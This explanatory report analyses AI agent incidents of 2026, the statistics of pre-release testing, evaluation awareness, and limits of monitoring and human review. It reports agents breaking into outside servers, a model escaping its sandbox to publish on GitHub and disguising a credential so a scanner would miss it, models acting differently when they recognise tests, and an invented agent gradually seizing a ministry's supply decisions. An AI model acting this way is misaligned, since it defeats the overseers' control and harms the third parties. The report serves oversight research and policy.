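| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI's internal hacking test | Hacking filters, product instructions, review of risky actions, monitoring of reasoning | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI | 8 days to OpenAI's alert, 9 to the link with Hugging Face | Many runs ended; Hugging Face contained the attack; OpenAI shut down the tests | Commands run on 41 servers; private data and code copied |
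| Anthropic's three incidents, from April | Tests built by Irregular | Hacking filters, live monitoring; internet left open by mistake | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Up to about 3 months | Registry removed the package; one model stopped itself; other runs ended | Three organisations' systems breached; 15 systems ran a malicious package |
| Anthropic's fourth incident, January | Test built by Irregular | As above | Anthropic, while gathering files for METR | About 7 months | The run ended | Outside systems breached |
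| AISI, July | AISI's hacking test | Hacking filters; internet open on purpose | AISI's security team | Up to 3 days | A maintainer refused the code; AISI shut down the test | None found |
| False police tip, July | Anthropic's automated website test | No validation step; internet open | Anthropic | 72 days | Spam marking | A false tip, which nobody acted on |

In every case, the agent had already acted on somebody else's system before its operator noticed. Outsiders' defences did a lot to limit the damage. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience, although some of the companies that Anthropic's models attacked never noticed the break-ins.

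Once operators recognised a problem, they acted quickly. AISI shut down its test in about an hour, and Anthropic and OpenAI stopped theirs within about a day. Most of the delay came earlier, when nobody was looking or when people who saw something did not realise what it meant. A faster shutdown procedure would therefore have helped much less than better monitoring and clearer rules on whom to tell.

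### What the cases imply about ordinary use

The companies argue that these cases are weak evidence about the models their customers use. The tests lacked many of the usual safeguards, and in most of them the models had instructions to carry out attacks. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and believes its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been sealed off as intended.

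The rate of misbehavior also depends heavily on the test conditions. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. AISI had given it a hard hacking task and an open internet connection, while Anthropic's total covers many kinds of test and several models. A customer can't use either rate to predict how an agent will behave on routine work such as sorting invoices.

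Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company runs many agents at once. If 4% of 30,000 agents would join an attack, for example, the reduction would cut the number from 1,200 to 12. METR traced the main message board in July to a single agent, so even a few could be enough to start something that others join.

The argument about missing safeguards is also much weaker when developers use models internally. OpenAI's research model was never going on sale, so a check tied to public release would not have covered it. Developers also have good reason to switch off filters whenever they measure a new model's dangerous abilities, so the same conditions will recur with more capable models. This supports Stix and colleagues' view that oversight has to begin before release. Some of the trouble also started without an instruction to hack, since OpenAI's agents first tried to get around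 the restrictions while working on a spreadsheet and a protein file.

The cases are therefore weak evidence about how often customers' agents will misbehave, but fairly strong evidence that leading developers in mid-2026 could not reliably notice when their own agents misbehaved. The second finding does not depend on which filters were on. OpenAI staff had seen the message board in May, and better filters would not have helped them work out whom to warn.

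Supporters of deployment oversight can fairly reply that most of the remedies are ordinary. AISI is adding live monitoring and tighter network controls to its hacking tests. Anthropic has set security requirements for partners that test its unreleased models without safeguards against hacking. OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Its staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. If the new rule had applied then, it might have stopped the test two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face.

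That depends on a person or program classifying the alert as severe. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it improved that monitoring after studying the incident. The company calls the incident a "warning shot" and says models are now capable enough for loss of control to be a real possibility.

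## What tests before release can rule out

Tests before release can be useful, even though Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of the severe misalignment behind its incidents. When a developer runs a model thousands of times without a failure, simple statistics show how much the developer has learned.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its runs, and that the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chance of failure in the next. The chance of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can work out how large p could be before a clean record became surprising. If a chance below 5% counts as surprising, the largest credible value of p satisfies

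(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If a model completes n test runs without failing, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails in no more than about 3/n of runs. This is called the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, for example, the upper limit is about 1%. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

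Doctors have used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. Drug safety specialists apply it to side effects that did not occur in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can make a side effect look more common than it is, because the bound depends only on the number of patients. Likewise, an AI system that completes n test runs without failing may have a true failure rate far below 3/n, or even zero, but those runs alone cannot show that.

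A developer who wants to show that a model fails in at most one run in a million needs about 3 million clean runs. If each run is a 20-hour task, the test takes 60 million agent-hours, or 25 days with 100,000 agents working in parallel. The developer would also need a reliable way to spot a failure in each 20-hour log. If customers then start 10 million such runs a day, a model that meets this bound could still fail ten times a day.

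| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Agent-hours at 20 hours a run | Failures the bound allows at 10 million runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 6,000 | 100,000 a day |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 | 1,000 a day |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 60 million | 10 a day |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 60 billion | 1 every 100 days |

In this example, customers would start more runs in their first eight hours than the developer did in the whole test. This is an advantage of learning from use, but the failures then happen to real people.

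Published safety tests are too small to rule out rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined eight widely used sets of test questions, the largest of which had 2,100. A model that passes that whole set can be given a failure rate below about 1 in 700. Kaur thinks such tests work well for common failures and that critics are wrong to call them worthless. A model that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 questions in a row. But a model that fails once in 10,000 times would pass AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, about 95% of the time.

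Many test questions are also variations on one another, so they are not independent. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each group of variations and ρ is the correlation within a group. With 25 questions in each group and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A set of 520 questions then provides about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the bound rises from about 0.6% to about 2%.

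### Dangerous tasks with several steps

An escape usually takes several steps, and an agent completes all of them so rarely that testers often check each step separately. For instance, they might give an agent a stolen password and see whether it can use it to reach another machine. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what a clean record on such tests proves about an agent that keeps trying.

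In one of their examples, a task has four steps, and an agent has failed all ten test attempts at each step. The developer wants to be 97.5% confident that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. These results support that claim for up to 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

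The difference arises because an agent that loses its progress needs four successes in a row, while an agent that keeps its progress needs only four in total. Forty failures are still compatible with a success rate of about 8.8% at each step. At that rate, the chance of four successes in a row from any given starting point is 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. With 169 attempts there are 166 possible starting points, so the total risk is about 1%. For an agent that keeps its progress, the risk passes 1% at the eleventh attempt.

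OpenAI's escaped agents shared a message board, so when one completed a step, hundreds could build on it. The smaller number is probably the better guide to agents like these. The calculation also assumes that an agent is no more likely to complete a step in real use than when it starts from a point the testers prepared. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that the tests do not check this assumption.

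### When tests do not resemble use

All these bounds assume that the tests resemble the work the model does after release. Kaur shows that without this assumption, finding no failures in testing puts no limit on the failure rate in use.

A model that misbehaves only when its task is impossible, and then half the time, would complete 3 million solvable test tasks without a failure. If one in 1,000 of its 10 million daily tasks in real use were impossible, it would fail 5,000 times a day instead of the ten that the bound seemed to allow. Anthropic's tests had a gap of this kind. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted targets.

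The assumption also fails if a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. Models are fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), 12 models judged whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, and the leading closed models also did well above chance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier reading the internal activity of any of six models could separate test prompts from real ones, with scores above 0.7. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

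Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how often OpenAI's o3 took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Removing the model's remarks about being in a test from its written reasoning raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.

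A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic found signs of recognition in the internal activity of Mythos Preview 6.5% of the time, but the model mentioned it only 0.8% of the time.

The rule of three gives a weaker bound when a model recognises some of its tests. If a model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those, only 300,000 of 3 million clean runs are evidence of how it behaves in use. The bound on its failure rate rises to 1 in 100,000, which allows 100 failures a day instead of ten. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean runs can bound its failure rate in use, which is the situation Cohen and colleagues fear.

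### Anthropic's attempt to reproduce its worst incident

After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic used a simulated internet to recreate the one involving Mythos 5. An AI auditor gave each model a hacking exercise that it could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system.

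A second test gave models ordinary software tasks that they could not finish without probing their sandbox or breaking out of it. A third was a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. The table compares Mythos 5 with two newer models.

| Behaviour | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm in the hacking exercise (150 runs) | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Attempt to leave the sandbox during software work | 59% | 15% | 0% |
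| Attack on the simulated Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic also ran the test on a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to cheat, and that model attacked in 38% of runs. The zeros in the last row therefore don't come from a test too weak to provoke an attack from any model. Kaur recommends comparisons like this, known as positive controls, and notes that developers almost never report how often their tests catch such a model. A model that attacked as often as the cheating one would pass a single run 62% of the time but seven independent runs less than 4% of the time (0.62⁷ ≈ 0.035), though a model that attacked more rarely could still pass all seven.

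Anthropic is unsure how far the results apply outside the simulation. In every harmful run, the model had correctly decided that the situation was at least partly fake. The auditor also tries to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic does not know how often impossible tasks with unclear permissions arise in real use. The rate of severe harm on real systems could therefore be much lower than 30%. However, Mythos 5 attacked the real internet after deciding that it was a simulation. If a model behaves recklessly whenever it thinks nothing is real, its safety depends on judging correctly what is real. The improvement since Mythos 5 is probably genuine, because it appears in both tests where the models misbehaved, but the rates themselves are poor predictors of behaviour in use.

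Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release shows how easily a test can miss a problem. Anthropic trained two versions, one with and one without some tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. The version without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen before. Staff found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers removing the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment.

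Small differences between models are hard to detect even with a well-designed test. Kaur calculates that if one model fails 1% of the time and another fails 0.5% of the time, testers need about 3,700 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 520 questions, the chance is about 23%.

### How good the published evidence is

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. Three reviewers graded each study on construct validity (whether it measures what it claims to measure), content validity (whether it covers all the important parts of the property), and external validity (whether its findings would hold outside the experiment). Some studies covered more than one property, so the numbers in the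 table add up to more than 19.

| Property | Studies | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Agency (acting and planning independently) | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal in training) | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores answers) | 2 | Weakly plausible |
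| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and what situation it is in) | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible |

The overall judgment on loss of control was "weakly plausible". This label is a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability, so a disaster with a 1% chance and one with a 50% chance could both receive it if the studies of each had similar flaws.

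No study had high external validity. Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible researchers may never achieve it for the most dangerous properties. To show under realistic conditions that a system can spread across the internet and resist removal, researchers would have to let it try. AISI gave agents real internet access in July, and some targeted real people. The lack of strong evidence may therefore reflect what researchers can safely do, and does not show that systems lack these abilities. But these experiments also can't support confident claims about the danger.

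The reviewers were unanimous on only 60% of their scores. Stricter grading would lower most of the properties to "speculative", while more generous grading would raise agency and strategic deception to "highly plausible". The reviewers also preferred influential studies, which tend to report striking results. Their review leaves out passive loss of control, so it provides no evidence about most slow failures.

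The review's main limitation is that it covers models only up to mid-2025. Its judgment on situational awareness already looks doubtful for newer models, which are good at recognising tests. The 2026 incidents also supply some of the realism that the earlier studies lacked, since they involved real companies and people. But they were not experiments, so their causes are harder to establish.

### Better tests

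Developers can build tests from real incidents. Anthropic has made its three recreated scenarios a standard part of testing before release. These tests should help catch a repeat of the same behaviour, but they cover only failures that have already happened. A later model may also recognise the scenarios if descriptions of them enter its training data.

Longer test runs would show how a model's earlier actions affect its later ones. In one experiment, Anthropic replayed parts of Mythos 5's attack and inserted a reminder to leave alone any system not named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came right before its next action, but in only 40% when it took three more turns in between. A short test that puts the rule right before the decision would miss this drop. Anthropic is therefore adding runs of thousands of turns, impossible tasks and groups of agents to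 its tests.

Long runs use more agent-hours, though, so a developer can do fewer of them. With a million agent-hours, a developer could do a million one-hour runs and bound the failure rate at 3 in a million, or do 50,000 runs of 20 hours and bound it at 60 in a million. Researchers can save time by starting from the middle of a recorded run, but a newer model then has to continue another model's plan, and may behave differently than if it had done the whole run itself.

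Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have much deeper access to models than basic access, which only lets them send prompts and read the answers. Apollo asks for the model's unedited reasoning, versions with weaker safeguards, permission to train the model further, and access to its internal activity. If a developer has a tool that suppresses a model's recognition that it is being tested, Apollo thinks outside evaluators should have an equivalent.

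This access would let evaluators estimate how many tests a model had recognised and calculate the bound from the rest. They could also repeat the o3 experiment on new models. Apollo's business is testing models, so it has an interest in wider access, but the o3 results support its case. However, a classifier that scores just above 0.7 will often confuse tests with real use, and suppressing recognition might change other behaviour. Anthropic had full access to Mythos 5 and still missed the problem, so access helps only if evaluators also think of the right situations to test.

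A safety case can combine test results with other evidence. Suppose 30,000 clean runs suggest that a model tries to escape in at most 1 run in 10,000, and other evidence suggests that its sandbox stops all but 1 in 1,000 attempts. If the two figures are independent, at most 1 run in 10 million ends in an escape, which is up to one escape a day at 10 million runs a day. If somebody has left the internet connection open, as happened in Anthropic's incidents, the sandbox doesn't stop any attempts, and there could be up to 1,000 escapes a day. Writing out the argument would make clear that someone had to check the connection, though they would still have to do it.

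Kaur suggests a safety case could include a calculated limit on how much each piece of evidence should change a reader's confidence. This would prevent a developer from using a small test to support a large claim. Kaur is unsure whether this would work in practice, because real safety cases mix numbers with judgement.

### What a passed test justifies

Passing tests before release can be enough when the possible failure is a deviation, such as an office agent buying a flight by mistake, which the firm can cancel. After 3,000 test runs without this mistake, the firm can expect it at most once in 1,000 runs and decide whether the agent is still worth using. If the tests were misleading, the firm will find out quickly and lose little money.

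Bounded loss of control begins at about $1.4 billion of damage on the scale that Stix and colleagues use. If one run in a million caused that much damage, the average cost would be $1,400 per run, which is more than most tasks are worth. To show that the average was below $1, a developer would need about 4 billion runs without such a failure. Passing a test therefore cannot justify giving an agent direct control of a power grid. It can help justify a more limited use, such as work on a disconnected copy of the grid's software, where other barriers would contain a failure.

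For strict loss of control, even one failure is too many. At 10 million runs a day, the failure rate would have to be below about 1 in 365 billion to keep the risk under 1% for a single year. Showing this would take more than a trillion test runs without a failure, and the result would still cover only the situations the testers had thought of. Stix and colleagues argue that nobody could credibly verify complete safety in advance, because that would mean ruling out every unknown way a system could fail.

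Tests before release can support the claim that a system lacks an ability it would need to cause a catastrophic failure, such as copying itself to another machine. For such a claim to hold up, testers need to try hard to bring the ability out and have good reason to believe the system is not hiding it. They also need to repeat the tests whenever the developer retrains the system or gives it new tools.

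## Whether monitoring can catch harm that no single action reveals

Tests before release cover only the situations that testers thought of, so monitoring has to catch other failures while the model is running. The simplest monitor checks each action separately, so it misses harm that comes from a sequence of actions. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes an agent that is allowed to read internal documents and to send email. If it reads a document containing passwords and then sends an email, it can leak the passwords.

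### OpenAI's paused model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and let a limited group of staff use it under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside it. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behaviour.

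In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's rules called for entries on the public site GitHub. The model followed the contest's rules, spending an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then publishing its entry. OpenAI quickly closed the entry and the leak did little damage, but nobody could undo it because other contestants had already seen the method, and six later records cite it.

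In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions from the server that scored a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it recognised a login credential. The model then disguised the credential so the scanner would miss it, and told the user it was doing so.

Like the controls on most AI assistants, OpenAI's had blocked forbidden actions and asked the user to approve sensitive ones. A series of actions can lead to a bad outcome even if each one passes these checks. A model can also learn from refusals about what the checks block, and a model that works for days has time to try many alternatives.

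OpenAI paused access and built a trajectory-level monitor, which reviews the whole sequence of actions to identify the outcome they are leading towards. In the credential case, a check on single actions finds only harmless-looking text, while a trajectory-level monitor can detect that the model's last attempt failed and that it is now trying the same thing in disguise. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs.

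OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI rated every miss as low severity. In one miss, the model explored other machines in its user's area without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter machines belonging to other employees. In another, it issued a command to stop every program it could on its machine. The command did no harm only because it timed out, so the low rating was partly due to luck.

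The result is encouraging but hard to judge, because OpenAI gives no catch rate or false alarm rate and the model did not always repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the replay. OpenAI restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks. On the same day, its staff linked the break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI's own hacking tests. Those tests had run without monitoring of the agents' reasoning, and even a good monitor cannot prevent harm in runs it does not cover.

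### When to intervene

A monitor has to decide both whether and when to stop an agent. *StepSafe* (2026) points out that existing monitors learn which actions are unsafe, but not the last step at which intervening would still prevent the harm.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PASTABench*, tested the timing of interventions on 1,139 invented agent runs. In each run, they marked the first visible sign of danger and the step that would make the harm irreversible. For example, an agent cleaning up files might see a label marking some of them as critical, and later issue a command to delete all the files without confirmation. The steps in between are a small warning window. A perfect intervention had to fall within this window and identify the type of danger correctly.

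The best of 16 models, GPT-4o, stopped the agent at the right time in 41% of runs. On average, the models stopped it before any sign of danger in 47% of runs and too late in fewer than 1%. These models are old, and current ones may do much better. Many of the weaker models were reacting to alarming words. When the researchers replaced those words with neutral ones, the models largely lost their ability to anticipate danger, though the leading closed models did not. A monitor that depends on alarming words will do worst when every step looks ordinary.

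Even rare premature stops add up over a long task. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless step in 1,000, an agent that takes 500 harmless steps has a 39% chance of at least one interruption (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). Users who face this every day will want to turn the monitor off. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor deliberately cautious and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

### Repeated checks and shared mistakes

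Long tasks also give a monitor more chances to catch real misbehaviour. Suppose an agent takes ten bad steps and a monitor catches each with probability 0.3. If its errors are independent, the chance that it misses all ten is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028, or about 3%.

If the monitor makes the same mistake at every step, ten checks catch no more than one would, and the monitor misses the whole sequence 70% of the time.

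Most monitors probably fall somewhere in between. For example, a monitor might never detect half of the tricks an agent could use, but catch 60% of the steps that use the other half. It would catch 30% of bad steps on average, yet miss the entire sequence about half the time. A developer therefore cannot use the average catch rate alone to work out how well a monitor protects long tasks.

The incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems are an example of a shared mistake. Anthropic replayed three of them to see what its monitors would have caught. One monitor, the classifier behind "auto mode" in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, checks each proposed action and can refuse it. Another, an offline monitor, reads records after the event.

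| Model in the incident | Actions that auto mode would have refused | Result from the offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, or about 50% without the model's reasoning |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident, but probably only because the model described the harm |

The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most worrying. Mythos 5 kept writing, falsely, that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor classified almost every action in the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

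However, removing the reasoning can also make a monitor miss harm. In the research model's case, the monitor found nothing to flag in the actions and results alone. It caught the incident because the model eventually identified the harm in its reasoning. A developer could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, but would then have more alarms to check.

Auto mode did badly on the research model, perhaps because the attack looked like an ordinary hacking exercise and auto mode's instructions said not to block those. Auto mode asks the user to step in after three refusals in a row. If refusals were independent, three consecutive actions by Mythos 5 would trigger this request 29% of the time (0.66³), compared with about 0.03% for the research model (0.07³).

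Anthropic also has live monitors that block an action before it runs. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that these monitors look for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If a monitor finds either, it ends the task and alerts a person. In the replay, the monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But Anthropic had built them in response to the incidents, so the replay is weak evidence about how they would handle an unfamiliar failure.

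### The burden of review

Checking whether a monitor's alarms are real is difficult when serious failures are very rare. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found seven bad runs, or about one in 69 million. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts that the first scan passed to it, people would have had to read about 9,200 false alarms to find those seven, and a reviewer who dismissed every alarm would have been right 99.9% of the time.

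Something similar happened on a smaller scale at Anthropic, which uses automated monitors to find faulty training tasks, such as those that reward cheating. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the alarms as false, so faulty tasks stayed in training longer.

Reviewing only a sample of transcripts saves work but can miss rare events. Before the incidents came to light, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on a sample of its test transcripts. A random 10% sample would miss all seven bad runs 48% of the time (0.9⁷), and a 1% sample would miss them all 93% of the time. For failures this rare, a monitor has to read every transcript, which only another AI system can do at this scale.

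### How human review weakens

Human approval is also less reliable than it sounds. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they are needed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to AI agents and argues that "oversight degrades the overseer".

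Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers worked on a coding task with an agent that kept asking for permission. At one point the researchers replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

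Adding human approval to the classifier would also have helped very little, since the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real programmer. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. Still, Anthropic's users approve 97% of permission requests in ordinary work, so the testers' habits were probably not unusual.

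*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that more approval requests can make oversight worse. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions, one of them dangerous. A selective filter sends the reviewer only ten, with a 90% chance of including the dangerous one. If the reviewer catches it at the 17% rate of fresh testers, the overall chance of stopping it is about 15% (0.90 × 0.17). If the reviewer has to approve all 300 actions and the dangerous one comes late, the chance falls to 5%, the catch rate for tired testers.

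Reviewers' attention can also decline over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the earliest tenth of their reviews and the latest, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%.

Improvements in the agents' code could explain both the higher approval and the fewer comments. Yu and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no direct measure of code quality. However, a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which is some evidence that better code is not the whole explanation. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Declining attention is a plausible explanation, but the study does not prove it.

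Some of the decline is deliberate. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) checked less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time, or when the AI had done well before. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Checking less after a good record is reasonable for minor errors, which would probably have shown up already if they were frequent, but much less reasonable for a rare disaster, which a good record can hardly rule out.

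Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers rotate reviewers, train them to notice fatigue, and give them regular practice at doing the work themselves. People also seem to pay more attention to a plan than to its individual steps. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections may reflect taste rather than safety concerns, but a plan still shows the user what a sequence of actions is meant to do.

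### Authority handed over piece by piece

Tired users often stop reviewing altogether. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. No single rule gives an agent much authority, but together the rules can let it do almost anything. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules while it is on.

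Experienced users may still pay attention to what an agent does. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often when something looks unusual. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase in interruptions as small. Interrupting when something looks unusual may suit a programmer who can recognise a strange result, but it does not help with a slow failure in which every result looks normal.

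In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) describe how an institution could lose control in this way. In what they call institutional compromise, an organisation gives an agent access to powerful systems, and the agent exploits or mishandles that access, causing significant harm.

In one invented example, a defence ministry puts an agent in charge of military supplies. To improve efficiency, the agent reroutes deliveries and chooses suppliers in ways the commanders did not intend. It gives convincing explanations whenever anyone asks. After six months the ministry cannot easily overrule it without disrupting operations. The ministry discovers the problem only when fighting interrupts supplies and the front-line troops run short.

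The ministry gave the agent in this example all the access it uses, so there may be no break-in or other single event to investigate. A trajectory-level monitor might detect only a series of sensible purchases, unless someone had given it the commanders' goals. Bollinger and colleagues suggest checking the ministry's records instead for signs such as spending that shifts towards fewer suppliers or away from the stated strategy, or a series of contract changes that gradually widens the agent's role.

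These records often go back decades, so an analyst could compare the years before and after the agent arrived. But a change in suppliers could also be a real improvement rather than a sign of compromise. Bollinger and colleagues accept that public records are unlikely to reveal the compromise directly, and that outsiders cannot see whether the agent's advice matches the commanders' intentions. They based their work on 14 expert interviews and have not tested their methods on a real case. They argue that this kind of failure needs no new AI abilities, because organisations already give agents legitimate access and review an agent's work less carefully as it proves useful.

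### Gradual disempowerment

The same process could affect a whole society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and government even if no AI system seized power.

The argument starts from why companies and governments serve people today. People influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. Both also depend on people's work. Companies need employees and customers, governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers who will obey. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national income for over a century. If AI does most of the work, companies and governments will have less need to keep people satisfied.

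Competition would drive the change, because companies and governments that kept people in charge could fall behind rivals that did not. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that are funded by oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. A government funded by taxes from AI companies might likewise have little reason to listen to voters.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect changes in one area to weaken protection in others. Companies that profit from AI can lobby against limits on it. State support for people who have lost their jobs protects their incomes but makes them more dependent on the state. They conclude that the process could become irreversible and might even end in extinction. The early steps are plausible, but extinction depends on many further steps for which there is no direct evidence.

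### The state of vulnerability

A society could also become vulnerable long before it suffered any harm. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues define a "state of vulnerability" as one in which at least one very advanced AI system has, or could acquire, enough ability, resources and authority that a single trigger could realistically cause bounded or strict loss of control. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction.

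People might create this state by giving a system more access each time it does well. Suppose the power company that disconnected its agent from the grid has two good years. It lets the agent install small updates, then larger ones, and finally gives it direct control during storms. Nothing has gone wrong, but one fault could now black out a region. An AI system might also expand its own access by exploiting weaknesses, or both could happen together.

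Stix and colleagues call loss of control "suspended" when the conditions for a disaster exist but none has happened. A clean record during this period is poor evidence of safety. If the chance of a disaster is 2% a year, there is an 82% chance of ten years without one (0.98¹⁰), but a 64% chance of at least one within 50 years. The yearly chance may also rise as the system gets new abilities and permissions, which would make a clean early record even weaker evidence about later years. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend avoiding or delaying this state, and using several layers of safeguards if it arrives anyway.

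### What to measure when nothing is breached

A monitor for slow failures needs a measurement it can compare with a baseline. Suppose a power company keeps 15% of its capacity in reserve, and each software update made by an AI agent reduces this by 0.2 percentage points. A rule that rejects any update that reduces the reserve by more than 0.5 points will approve every one of them, and after 50 updates the reserve will be down to 5%. A rule that the reserve must never fall below 12% would stop the process after 15 updates. The second rule works because it checks the state of the grid rather than the agent's individual actions.

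Similar measures are possible for people and institutions. The first four rows of the table list suggested measures for a single organisation, and the last row draws on proposals by Kulveit and colleagues.

| What may change | Possible measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' attention | Share of deliberately planted faults that they catch | Reviewers may learn to recognise planted faults |
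| The agent's authority | Its permissions, and the money it can spend without approval | An increase may be justified |
| Staff's ability to take over | Time needed to restore the service by hand in a drill | Drills cost money and interrupt work |
| Physical safety margins | Distance from a fixed minimum | Someone must know in advance which margin matters |
| People's influence over society | AI's share of national income and of major business decisions | Nobody knows what level is dangerous |

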